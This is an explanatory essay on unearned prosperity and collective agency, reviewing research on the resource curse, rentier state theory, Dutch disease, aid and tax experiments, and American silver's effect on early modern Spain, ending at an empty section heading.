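# Rentier states, foreign aid and imposed modernization: what real cases of unearned prosperity show about a society's agency

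## What counts as unearned prosperity, and how could it harm a society's agency?

Unearned prosperity is wealth or technology that a society enjoys without having produced it through its own work and institutions. Examples include Kuwait's oil income, the silver that Spain shipped home from the Americas, and the foreign grants that pay for much of what some poor governments do. Economists, historians and anthropologists have long studied such cases, mostly in separate literatures. They share a worry that people may lose some of their ability to run their own affairs when their prosperity comes from elsewhere. The same worry applies to any future in which AI systems produce most of what people use.

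*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) traces the suspicion that unearned wealth harms a society to Machiavelli, Bodin and Montesquieu, who thought that generous natural endowments made citizens short-sighted and lazy. Adam Smith also warned governments against encouraging gold and silver mines, though partly for a different reason, which was that searching for them bankrupted most people who tried it. The term "resource curse", which first appeared in print in 1993, refers to the claim that resource wealth tends to harm growth, government or peace. Ross counts hundreds of studies that support the claim and a handful that call the curse an illusion. Most of the support concerns petroleum, the only resource consistently associated with bad outcomes, apart from diamonds dug out of riverbeds, which are consistently associated with civil conflict.

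Oil is one of several kinds of case compared here. Economists define rent as income above what it takes to bring a resource into use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, $60 of the price is rent. Foreign aid is money, goods or advice that a government or international organisation provides for another country's benefit. Welfare income is money a state pays people who have not earned it through a job, and it is relevant here when it supports most of a community. Imposed modernization means new institutions, infrastructure or technology that an outside power introduces without the population's consent, as with many colonial railways. Self-directed adoption means taking up foreign technology or institutions on terms the adopting society sets. Including it in the comparison separates the effects of not having invented something from the effects of not having chosen it.

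Whether income is "unearned" also depends on who is supposed to have earned it. Political economists mostly use the word for government revenue that does not come from taxes, as Ahmed (2017) explains in *The Political Economy of Unearned Foreign Income*. He includes remittances, the money that migrant workers send home. A Pakistani labourer in the Gulf has worked for that money but his government has not, and it still benefits because it can spend less on public clinics once his family pays for a private one. In *Death Without Taxes*, Moore (1998) treats earning as a matter of degree. A state earns its income to the extent that officials put organised effort into raising it and citizens get real services in return. By that standard, a tax that soldiers extort at a roadblock is barely earned.

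### What collective agency consists of

Collective agency is a society's ability to choose its direction, act on that choice and hold accountable the people who act on its behalf. Nobody can measure it directly, but four observable indicators together approximate it.

One aspect of a society's agency is whether citizens can hold the government to account by seeing the budget, taking officials to court or removing their rulers. Another is whether people can produce and maintain what they use, such as whether someone in a village can repair its pump. A third is who chooses the society's direction, which depends on who drafts the plans and who can refuse them. A fourth is whether people act to improve their own lives, for example by learning a trade, starting a business or organising a protest.

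A society can have one of these without another. The rulers of an oil monarchy can set its course with little foreign interference while their subjects have no vote. A colony's railway mechanics can be excellent and all local, yet have no say in where the line goes. So a windfall's effect on agency will often be mixed, and a single verdict on a country can hide a gain in one respect and a loss in another.

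Some theories tie the four together. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on*, a review article from United Arab Emirates University, sets out the classic account of oil states, in which few citizens help create the wealth, so income becomes a windfall of citizenship rather than a reward for work. The state then hands out jobs and benefits in exchange for loyalty, which discourages people from participating actively in economic or political life. A related argument, that oil money frees governments from having to answer to taxpayers, is the core of rentier state theory. The account is plausible, but it has several steps, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For example, citizens may stop taking risks in business but still complain loudly about the government.

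### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about unearned prosperity tend to mix up two claims. The harm claim is that the gift later does damage, such as closing factories, corrupting officials and eroding skills, so that when the money stops people are worse off than if it had never come. The loss claim is that something valuable is lost even if all goes well.

The harm claim alone gives no reason to object to a hypothetical country whose people are healthy, rich and decently governed, and will stay so, thanks to machines that foreigners designed and keep running. According to the loss claim, these people still lack something that their poorer neighbours have, because the neighbours built their country themselves.

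Historical cases can test only the harm claim. A historian can compare wages, literacy, tax receipts or elections before and after a windfall, and argue about what would have happened without it. Such comparisons cannot test the loss claim, which assumes that the outcomes are good. Testimony cannot test it either. Letters and petitions sometimes show that people resented what outsiders gave them, but if they were miserable, then not all went well, and their misery is evidence for the harm claim. Evidence that people were content would not refute the loss claim, because its defenders will answer that contented people can be missing something too. Whether they are depends on what makes a life or a society go well, which data on a country such as Venezuela cannot settle.

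### Dutch disease, step by step

One well-studied route to harm is Dutch disease, the loss of other export industries when an inflow of foreign money raises local wages and prices. *Dutch Disease* (Ebrahimzadeh 2017), an International Monetary Fund explainer, traces the name to the Netherlands, where natural gas discoveries in the 1960s strengthened the guilder and made other Dutch exports less competitive. The standard model, from *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary 1982), divides an economy into energy, manufacturing and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactures, while local supply and demand set the price of services.

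In a hypothetical example, a factory sells shirts abroad at $100 a crate. The factory spends $60 of that on wages and $30 on imported cloth and machinery, leaving a margin of $10, or 10%. It cannot charge more because foreign buyers can get the same shirts elsewhere. The country then begins to export oil.

1. The oil brings in foreign money, and the government and the public spend a good part of it at home, on houses, restaurant meals and haircuts.
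2. Nobody can import a haircut, so the prices of such services go up, and the businesses that provide them can afford to pay more for staff. Corden and Neary call this the spending effect.
3. The oil company hires people as well and draws them out of other work, which is the resource movement effect. It is small where the energy sector needs few workers, and Corden and Neary thought that this was so in Britain.
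4. Wages across the country rise by 20%, and the factory has to match them or lose its workers. Its wage bill goes from $60 a crate to $72 and its total cost from $90 to $102. It still gets $100. It now loses $2 on every crate, and sooner or later it closes.

A builder who faces the same rise in wages can pass it on, because his customers have more money than before and no foreign builder undercuts him, but the exporter cannot. The damage depends on labour's share of the exporter's costs. If wages had taken only $30 of each $100, the rise would have cost it $6 and it would have survived on a margin of 4%. The exporter can suffer even if wages in local money stay the same. Where the currency floats, the oil income pushes up its value, and a 20% rise against the dollar raises the same wage bill by 20% in dollars. Oil is not the only possible cause, and Ebrahimzadeh also lists foreign aid and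 foreign investment.

It is less clear that this should be called a disease. In Corden and Neary's model, everybody who leaves the shirt factory finds other work, and the boom raises the potential welfare of the country as a whole. Manufacturing shrinks if only labour can move between sectors, but it may not if capital can move too. Real wages may rise or fall, because workers also have to buy those more expensive services. *The Dutch disease revisited* (2023) reports several gaps between the theory's predictions and the evidence, and finds that resource booms raise the real exchange rate (local prices relative to world prices) more in resource-poor countries than in resource-rich ones.

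Some economists, Ebrahimzadeh notes, regard the shift out of manufacturing as a sensible adaptation if the new income is permanent. The stronger concern is that people learn to manufacture by doing it, so a country that gives it up may stop learning. If the oil lasts thirty years, wages can fall back afterwards, but by then the people who knew how to run a shirt factory will have retired. The country will have consumed more for a generation while becoming less able to produce. How much that matters depends heavily on whether the money keeps coming.

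### Why comparing countries misleads

Researchers have often tested the harm claim by checking whether countries that received a lot of unearned prosperity did worse than those that received little. This comparison has several flaws.

Many studies measure a country's dependence on resources by its fuel and mineral exports as a share of national income, which can make poor or war-torn countries look more dependent. Ross points out that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria when he was writing, yet Nigeria exported more because Americans consumed their own. So poverty is enough to make a country look rich in oil. War can also raise the measure. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 20 comes from oil exports. If a civil war halves the rest, income falls to 60 and the oil share rises from 20% to 33%, even though oil exports haven't changed. A researcher who then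 finds that oil dependence and civil war go together may be seeing reverse causation, because the war raised the measured dependence. Aid is probably the plainest example of reverse causation. Donors send money to countries that are already in trouble, so aid and trouble would go together even if every dollar helped.

A second difficulty is that countries differ before the windfall arrives, and those differences affect which countries get one. Cust and Harding (2020), in *Institutions and the Location of Oil Exploration*, compared drilling on either side of national borders in 88 countries between 1966 and 2010. They estimate that more than twice as much exploration took place on the side with better institutions, although borders should have little to do with the underlying geology. How much oil a country is known to have therefore depends partly on how well it is governed, which would tend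 to make oil look less harmful than it is. The export measure has the opposite bias, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

Prior conditions matter for particular regions too. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the Arabian Peninsula had tribal social structures, no class of large landlords, and few state institutions before the mid-twentieth century. Its politics might have been unusual even without oil. They also judge that very few current studies of oil and democracy have a research design that credibly deals with such problems.

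A natural experiment, a real situation that happens to resemble a randomised trial, would help. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) gives an example from schooling. American men with an extra year of education earned about 7% more, but perhaps abler men stayed in school longer. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger noticed that children born early in the year could leave school sooner than those born late in the same year. Because talent doesn't depend on birth date, they could use this difference to isolate the effect of an extra year of schooling, which they estimated at about 9%. The equivalent for oil would be a set of districts where a company drilled into similar rock and by chance found oil in some but not others.

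Ahmed describes a way to study the effects of aid using the world price of oil. When the price was high, between 1974 and 1984, Gulf states gave generously and hired many foreign workers. Each year, Muslim countries without oil received more aid and remittances than similar non-Muslim countries, by 6% to 10% of national income. The gap closed when the price collapsed. Politics in Jordan or Bangladesh had not moved the price, so the changes there as the money rose and fell are better evidence than a plain comparison of countries. Ahmed reports that the extra income made governments less likely to lose office, and that the aid made civil war less likely. Whether that amounts to harm depends on which part of collective agency one considers. However, the oil price changed aid, remittances and fuel bills at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them caused these effects.

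Natural experiments apply more narrowly than their reputation suggests. The schooling result holds only for people whose decision to stay or leave depended on their birthday. A comparison of districts cannot detect a change in the exchange rate, because every district uses the same currency. Some of the most interesting cases have no control group. Conclusions about Meiji Japan, for example, have to rest on the sequence of events, documents and imperfect comparisons with one or two neighbours.

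### Five questions for every case

Since the cases differ in so many ways at once, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who made the wealth? A country whose own engineers find and pump the oil has learned something that a country which only collects royalties has not.
2. Who decides how to use it? A parliament, a royal family and a foreign donor might all build the same hospital, but they answer to different people if it stands empty.
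3. Can the recipients learn to produce it? People can learn to build a locomotive or run a refinery. They cannot learn to make a silver deposit.
4. Can it stop? A donor can cut next year's budget and a mine can run out, whereas a technique that people have mastered is very hard to take away from them.
5. What else came with it? Colonial railways arrived with conquest and often with forced labour, and welfare payments reached many Indigenous communities after they had lost their land. If things went badly afterwards, the railway or the payments may have had little to do with it.

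## Does oil money make governments less answerable to citizens?

Rentier state theory is the best-known argument that oil money makes governments less answerable to citizens. A rentier state gets its revenue mainly from rents paid from abroad rather than from taxes on its citizens. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term that meaning in 1970, in an essay mostly about Iran's economic development. He remarked only at the end that governments with large oil rents could grow without taxing anybody, and that this made them independent of their citizens and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Smith and Waldner treat this remark as the foundation for the next two decades of work.

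Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 volume, *The Rentier State*. Beblawi added that the rent must go directly to the state and be generated by the work of only a few people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, points out that many mineral exporters meet these conditions, but exporters of coffee or cotton do not, because they employ more people and sell mostly through private businesses.

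The theory depends on a fiscal contract, in which citizens pay taxes and gain a say over government in return. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that people demanded representation because their kings kept trying to tax them. If so, a ruler funded by oil never has to make that bargain. Some of the case studies that Ross cites fit this account. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar answered less to their merchants after the discovery of oil, and pressure for representation in Jordan grew in the 1980s when foreign aid and remittances fell. But John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, saw little evidence that taxes had ever had this effect in the region. Heavy taxation had provoked revolts there without leading to demands for democracy.

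Low taxes are one of four ways rents might protect a ruler. He can also spend rents on patronage, meaning jobs, contracts and handouts for people whose support he needs, and on police and soldiers to control everyone else. Finally, rents can break the link between work and reward, which may keep people out of the trades and professions where they would learn to organise and bargain.

### A ruler's return on schooling

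On economic policy, Luciani argued that a government funded by taxes earns more as its citizens grow richer, while a thriving domestic economy adds little to the income of a government funded by oil, which depends on its wells and the world price. Gray, in *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*, quotes Luciani's conclusion about such a state: "all it needs is an expenditure policy".

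Suppose a government spends 100 on schools, and the pupils earn 400 more over their working lives as a result. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury collects 120 of that and gains 20. At 5%, it collects 20 and loses 80. The break-even rate is 25%, or higher if one counts interest over the decades it takes to recover the money. The schools raise incomes by four times their cost in both cases, but only the government with the higher tax rate recovers its money.

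Oil states have nevertheless built plenty of schools. Ross suggests that they can afford to subsidize education and health generously, and that this spending helps dampen dissent. A ruler can want schools for that reason whatever the tax rate. But an oil-funded ruler who builds schools to keep parents content has little financial stake in whether pupils learn skills employers would pay for. So the example is probably a better guide to the quality of schooling than to the number of schools.

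### The cross-country dispute

For thirty years the evidence for rentier state theory came mostly from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, with or without oil. Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 (autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and measured its reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of national income. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the country's democracy score five years earlier.

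A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. The estimated loss was greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if average income is $800 and 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Exports of food and other farm goods, which yield little rent, had no such effect.

Ross used the export measure that poverty inflates. According to a footnote in the article, oil and most of the other variables also had no statistically significant effect when Ross used fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each country only with itself at other times. The 1.5 points therefore come largely from differences between countries, which may have other causes.

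Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on this weakness. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. Among 53 resource-reliant countries, they found a pattern resembling this resource curse in eight, the opposite pattern in 19, and nothing conclusive in 26. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with more democracy.

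Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. The data cover two centuries, but for most of that time there was hardly any oil money. No country produced $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the rent until a wave of nationalisations that peaked between 1973 and 1976. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts the governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. The years before governments received much oil money are therefore weak evidence against a theory about governments that live on it.

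Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpret their data on 53 countries. Oil producers became more democratic on average, but countries without oil moved further in that direction, so the effect of oil can't be judged from the producers alone.

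This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, though the remaining effect is modest. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score by an estimated 1 point out of 100 over five years if oil's influence is assumed to have changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to have changed in 1984. The estimate varies so much with the choice of year that it calls for some caution. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Other things also changed around 1980, and many new democracies that followed were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, while many of the largest oil exporters are in the Middle East.

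Smith and Waldner think region explains much of the pattern. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic and the Middle East's have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and Southeast Asia's divided between democracies and dictatorships. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that low taxes can help democracy where a few families own most of the wealth, because oil lets the government spend on the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup.

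Smith and Waldner argue that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and even there they suspect survivorship bias, which arises when a sample includes only the cases that lasted. Small sheikhdoms such as Qatar became sovereign states partly because they had oil and foreign protectors, while larger neighbours absorbed similar places that had no oil. Those places might have been just as autocratic had they survived, but they are not in the data. Once Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a political curse. Ross's figures partly support them. When he added a variable for the Arabian Peninsula, his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60%, although it remained statistically significant.

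However, some of these monarchies also have the highest oil income per person. The theory predicts the largest effect there, so it is hard to discount them without discounting some real evidence too. Most of the results fit the claim that oil has probably helped some existing autocracies last longer since about 1980, which is narrower than the claim that oil hinders democracy. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and Andersen and Ross themselves cite studies that find no average effect on democracies.

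### Did good institutions come first?

*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) offers a model of why similar windfalls might have opposite effects. In the model, capable people choose between running a business and grabbing a share of the rents, for instance through bribery or political connections. Where courts and officials are weak, grabbing pays well, so a bigger rent draws people out of production and can leave the country poorer. Strong institutions make grabbing unprofitable, and the rent then adds to what businesses produce. In the paper's cross-country data, resources slowed growth mainly where institutions were poor, as the model predicts. The paper studies growth, but similar reasoning applies to accountability, because a working parliament can question the officials who manage oil revenue as well as those who collect taxes.

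Botswana is the usual example. In Ross's data for 1995 it relied on non-fuel minerals more than any other country, with exports, mostly diamonds, worth 35% of national income. By the logic of rentier state theory its government should have been among the least accountable in Africa. Instead it has held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966, and for decades it had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. The common explanation is that the country had fairly effective courts, and chiefs who had to consult public assemblies, before much diamond money arrived. (Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, is the standard rich example.)

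Botswana is an imperfect counterexample. One party won every national election until 2024, when voters removed it during a slump in diamond sales. Voters' satisfaction with good government would explain that record, but so would patronage that worked as long as the diamond money lasted.

Menaldo later reversed the causal order in *The Institutions Curse* (2016), arguing that states rely on oil because they are weak. A ruler who cannot run a tax office that reaches millions of people can still collect from a handful of oil companies. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes a similar result from the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that abundant resources went with better institutions and faster growth, while conflict and poor institutions led to dependence on resources. The distinction between abundance and dependence helps reconcile Menaldo's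 argument with Cust and Harding's finding, since good institutions can attract drilling while bad ones leave a country with little income besides oil.

If Menaldo is right, weak institutions produce both the dependence on oil and the unaccountable government, and taking the oil away would not help much. That is plausible for many countries, but it does not easily explain why the gap between oil producers and other countries opened only after the price rises of the 1970s, as Andersen and Ross found. Those rises brought more money to producers with very different institutions.

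### Evidence from inside countries

Places within one country share a constitution and much of their history, so comparing them avoids many of these difficulties. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian municipalities that receive royalties from offshore oil. Offshore wells bring few jobs to most of these towns, so the oil affects them mainly through their municipal budgets. Municipalities with more oil money reported spending more on services such as education and health, but living conditions improved much less than one would expect from that spending. Caselli and Michaels suspected that some of the money had gone missing.

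*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo et al., 2013) also uses data from Brazil, but on federal transfers. These jump when a municipality's population passes certain thresholds, so towns just above and just below a threshold differ in little except the money. Larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. These effects don't require taxes to fall. A bigger budget makes a theft of a given size harder to notice, and it makes office more attractive to people who want to steal. However, the gap between spending and results in the royalty towns may be partly due to caution, because royalties rise and fall with the oil price and a careful mayor will not hire permanent teachers with money that could be gone in two years.

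In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) tested the link between taxes and accountability directly, through an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a resource-rich district of Java that depends on central government transfers. Some participants paid a simulated tax to the district and learned how much of its revenue came from taxes, while others paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls. A few months before an election, the tax group was more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent, but showed little sign of being more willing to take part in politics.

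People in the windfall group were less interested in seeking information about the government, but no more tolerant of waste. Paler attributes the difference to a sense of ownership, because people who thought taxes made up more of the budget felt more strongly that the money was theirs. Repeating the analysis with the original data and code reproduced seven of eight claims, according to the *Keeping the Public Purse* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

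Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a real tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where most people had never before faced a formal tax. The charge was roughly $2 per household, about the median daily income, according to Weigel's post on a World Bank blog. Across 356 neighbourhoods, compliance rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. The share of people who attended a government town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government's performance rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, implying an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. Participating cost the average person as much as their household earned in a day, so people were not doing it merely to be polite to a researcher.

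Nearly nine in ten people in the taxed neighbourhoods still did not pay, so the collector's visit may have mattered more than the payment. Residents there also came to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it and had a greater duty to provide services. That would make sense if the campaign mainly persuaded them that the state functioned and that they could make demands of it. Men made up 75% of those at the town hall meetings, according to the ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, so the campaign did not reach everyone equally.

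The most direct evidence against the theory comes from *Taxation without representation* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2017), which reports identical experiments in Ghana and Uganda. Participants could sign petitions and donate money to support scrutiny of government revenue from taxes, oil or aid. About half took action over each source, and they were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil or aid. This held among better-educated people, wealthier people and taxpayers. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, which covers a separate set of six experiments in the same two countries, also reports no difference between oil and aid.

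The published version of the three-way comparison, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests two reasons for this result. Value-added taxes are hidden in shop prices, so many people barely notice paying them. Ghanaians and Ugandans also feel strongly that all public revenue, including oil revenue, belongs to them.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because people in Blora and Kananga were actually asked for money, while the treatment in Ghana and Uganda concerned where the money came from. Martin's laboratory games in Uganda are consistent with this. Taxing income that participants had earned raised their willingness to punish leaders by 12% overall and by 30% in the group with the most experience of paying taxes. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In Peruvian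 districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado (2024) found that people's sense of owning public revenue was easier to change for taxes than for the fees, and that low awareness of paying taxes weakened it.

A visible, direct tax therefore seems to prompt people to demand more. Rentier state theory also requires that people without such a tax stay quiet, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The fiscal contract also depends on officials responding to demands, and they can still ignore a petition or a crowded meeting.

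### Which mechanisms survive?

Ross tested whether oil weakens democracy through low taxes, government spending or military spending. If one of these explains oil's effect, the estimated effect should shrink once the statistical model accounts for it. Accounting for taxes reduced the estimate by 17%, government spending by 7%, and military spending by 6%. The three tests used different samples, so the figures can't strictly be added, but even their sum would leave about 70% of the effect unexplained. The effect of taxes on democracy faded within two or three years, while the effect of government spending lasted at least three.

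The evidence supports a weaker form of the low-tax mechanism. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states, with data going back to the late 1920s, that linked oil and coal rents to lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. But a windfall does not always replace taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them revenue from natural resources. The districts that received this revenue spent more but did not lower local taxes.

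The patronage explanation has better support, because the extra money in Brazil affected politics without any change in what residents paid. The evidence for repression is weaker. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces between 1985 and 1995, but they did not employ more soldiers, and military spending can also serve to defend against other countries. Exporters of other minerals spent less than average on their armed forces, though in Ross's main estimate they were no more democratic than oil exporters.

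The separation of reward from work has the least support as an explanation for autocracy. Countries with more workers in industry were more democratic, but Ross found no consistent link between oil and the kind of work people did. School enrolment and urbanisation did not help to predict democracy either. Separating reward from work may still damage skills and effort, but Gulf labour markets are a better place to look for evidence of that.

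Patronage leaves rulers less independent than Luciani supposed. Gray points out that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia both depend on oil, yet Kuwait has an assertive parliament and Saudi Arabia has almost no democratic institutions. He also notes that Gulf politics opened up somewhat during the oil boom of the 2000s, when the theory would predict the opposite. He calls the newer pattern "late rentierism". Saudi Arabia's population has roughly doubled since about 1980, and oil income per person has never returned to its 1970s level, so the government has to worry about jobs in a way earlier governments did not. Gulf rulers now consult more and respond to more complaints, but citizens cannot vote them out.

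## Did American silver stunt Spain's development?

American silver probably did Spain some long-run harm. But the best-known estimate of that harm relies heavily on a comparison with England, and there is less evidence on how the silver caused harm than on Spain's decline itself. The idea of a resource curse owes a lot to Spain, where writers were already blaming the silver for their country's troubles in 1600. The windfall is also old enough for historians to follow it through a boom and more than a century of decline.

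### Where the silver came from and what it paid for

Large-scale mining began in the late 1540s at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and at Zacatecas in Mexico. In *American treasure and the decline of Spain*, Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos (2022) estimate that Europe imported 7,500 tons of American silver in the sixteenth century, about nine times as much as the continent had held in 1492. Another 26,000 tons followed in the seventeenth century, though much of it went on to China.

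Private miners ran the silver mines and paid the Spanish Crown a tax of up to a fifth of what they produced. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, calculate that American revenue, almost all of it from silver, made up about 15% of the Crown's income in the third quarter of the sixteenth century and 29% at its peak in 1587–89. By comparison, oil and gas provided 24% of government revenue in Norway and 82% in Saudi Arabia in the early 2000s. Spain's kings always raised most of their money elsewhere, so Spain was not a rentier state. They spent their revenue on wars against France, the Dutch and England, and on the Escorial, a huge royal monastery. The Armada that failed to invade England in 1588 cost about 10 million ducats, roughly a year's revenue.

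Other people, often under compulsion, did the work that produced Spain's unearned wealth. *The Fruits of El Dorado* (Abad and Palma, 2021) describes how the Spanish authorities at Potosí adapted an Inca labour draft, the mita, to force Indigenous people into the mines for a minimum wage set by the Crown. Mexico had no such draft to adapt and relied on free workers, and Potosí also came to use more of them over time. Disease, war and social upheaval killed between a third and nine-tenths of the pre-conquest population of places such as Mexico and Peru. Estimates of how much the silver harmed Spain's economy leave all of this out.

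### What Spaniards made of it

By about 1600 the economy was in enough trouble that many writers, known as arbitristas, were trying to explain Spain's decline. One of them, Martín González de Cellorigo, wrote in 1600 that Spain was so fixed on American gold and silver that "she has forsaken the care of her own kingdoms". He added that all the metal in the New World would not make her as rich and powerful as she would otherwise have been.

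Others were happy with the arrangement. In 1675 Alfonso Núñez de Castro was content to let London, Holland and Milan keep making fine cloth as long as Madrid could enjoy it, since "all the world serves her and she serves nobody". He and Cellorigo both described a country that bought from abroad what it might have made at home, but they disagreed about whether that was a problem. Cellorigo also made a claim about how Spain would have fared without the silver, which he had no way to check.

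### Building a synthetic Spain

Charotti and colleagues try to check whether American silver stunted Spain's development by using synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for one country from a weighted average of others. Researchers choose the weights so that the stand-in matches the real country as closely as possible before some event, then attribute any later gap between the two to the event.

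Suppose Spanish income grew by 6% in the century before the silver came, while income grew by 4% in country A and 12% in country B. A blend of 75% A and 25% B also grows by 6%, so it can stand in for Spain. If income later rises from 100 to 120 in A and from 100 to 160 in B, the blend reaches 130. If Spain's actual income were 104, Spain would be 20% poorer than the blend.

Charotti and colleagues compare Spain with England, France, Sweden, and northern and central Italy from 1400 to 1750, using 1500 as the date of the event. They left out Portugal and the Netherlands because both had periods under Spanish rule, and Germany because its data start only in 1500. All the income figures are reconstructions. For example, historians infer Spain's from wages and land rents, but estimate England's from what its farms and industries produced.

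By the mid-seventeenth century, Spanish prices measured in silver were up to 200% higher than in the synthetic Spain. Income per head was close to 40% higher by 1600 and 40% lower by 1750. Those were the widest gaps in income. On average, income was 12% higher between 1550 and 1600, 17% lower between 1650 and 1750, and 8% lower over the whole period from 1500 to 1750. Charotti and colleagues kept the figure of about 40% for 1750 when they revised the paper for the *European Economic Review* in 2025.

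England makes up 73% of the synthetic Spain used for income per head. English incomes began to grow steadily in the mid-seventeenth century, so part of the gap may reflect England's success rather than Spain's failure. When Charotti and colleagues drop England, the boom and bust in income per head remain but become more erratic, and their result for the total size of the economy no longer holds. They suggest that Spain might have done as well as England if it had not been the first to receive the silver. That is possible, but very few countries did as well as England. Another series for Spanish incomes, which gives France and England about half the weight each, produces a similar pattern, and this is more reassuring.

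Campos (2023), an economist at the Bank of Spain, raised three further objections in *Discussion*. First, Spain also acquired colonies and new crops such as the potato after 1500, so one could present the same calculation as an estimate of their effects. Second, the method assumes that something changed at a definite date, whereas the silver built up over decades. Third, the comparison countries also received silver, in different amounts, so the size of the estimate depends on which of them get the most weight.

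Charotti and colleagues accept that the other countries also received silver, so their synthetic Spain is a country that got it second-hand. They say one cannot tell from the data what would have happened if nobody had found any. This makes the 40% gap harder to interpret, because silver seems to have helped the countries that received it later. Chen, Palma and Ward (2026) find in *Goldilocks* that American metals stimulated trade and investment in the rest of western Europe, while financial crises caused by the loss of shipments at sea did lasting damage to Spain. The gap in 1750 therefore probably combines a loss in Spain with a gain in England.

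Spain's neighbours also got American silver, much of it by selling goods to Spaniards. English clothiers had to make cloth to get it, so England largely earned its silver.

### How the Crown got around the Cortes

Castile, the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, had a parliament called the Cortes, in which 18 cities had votes. The king needed its consent for new taxes. If the fiscal contract works as its proponents think, a king fighting expensive wars should have had to give the Cortes more power in return for more money. Drelichman and Voth argue that silver let Charles V and his son Philip II avoid that bargain.

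An early sign of this came when Charles wanted to sail north to claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire. The Cortes voted him the money, but the cities disowned their representatives and rose in revolt, so he could not collect it. He paid for the voyage with gold plundered from the Aztecs.

Once the mines were producing, the Crown borrowed against them. German and Genoese bankers made it short-term loans because they expected the treasure fleets to bring enough silver to repay them. The Crown also issued long-term bonds and paid the interest from existing taxes. Neither kind of borrowing needed the consent of the Cortes. When silver and taxes could no longer cover the debts, the Crown stopped paying its lenders and asked the Cortes to raise taxes. By then the armies were already in the field, and the Cortes would have put them at risk by refusing.

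In 1575 Philip suspended payments and asked for three times as much from the main sales tax. While the Cortes resisted, Spanish regiments that had gone unpaid for more than a year sacked Antwerp, a loyal city, and turned the Flemish population against Spain. The Cortes then agreed to double the tax and got no extra control over how he spent the money. By 1598 the Crown's long-term debt was seven times its annual revenue. Henry VIII of England, who had no silver mines, never managed to borrow more than twice his annual revenue.

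Silver let the king spend first and negotiate afterwards, when the Cortes had little left to bargain with. Oil is supposed to free a government from its citizens by sparing them taxes, but Castilians' taxes went up.

The argument fits the 1570s better than the decades that followed. After the Armada, the Cortes attached conditions to new taxes and had a commission supervise the money. The king began packing this commission with his own men in the 1620s, and after 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies. But the Crown's silver income was already falling in the early seventeenth century, and a king with less silver should have needed the Cortes more. Drelichman and Voth answer that the habits of government formed during the boom outlasted it. They may be right, but their claim is hard to test, and they concede that what would have happened without the silver "defies analysis".

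Silver may also have drawn able people out of useful work. Drelichman (2005), in *All that glitters*, argued that as mining income fell and the Crown raised taxes, skilled people moved into the nobility, which was sheltered from tax and produced little. Crawford (2004), in *The fight for privilege and status in early modern Castile, 1465-1598*, reported that tens of thousands of Castilians went to court in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to claim the noble status of hidalgo. But Drelichman (2007), in *Sons of Something*, later concluded that tax exemptions alone could not explain the rush for noble status, and that the main motive was to gain control of local government. He found no evidence linking the rush to economic stagnation.

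### War, wool, population and older institutions

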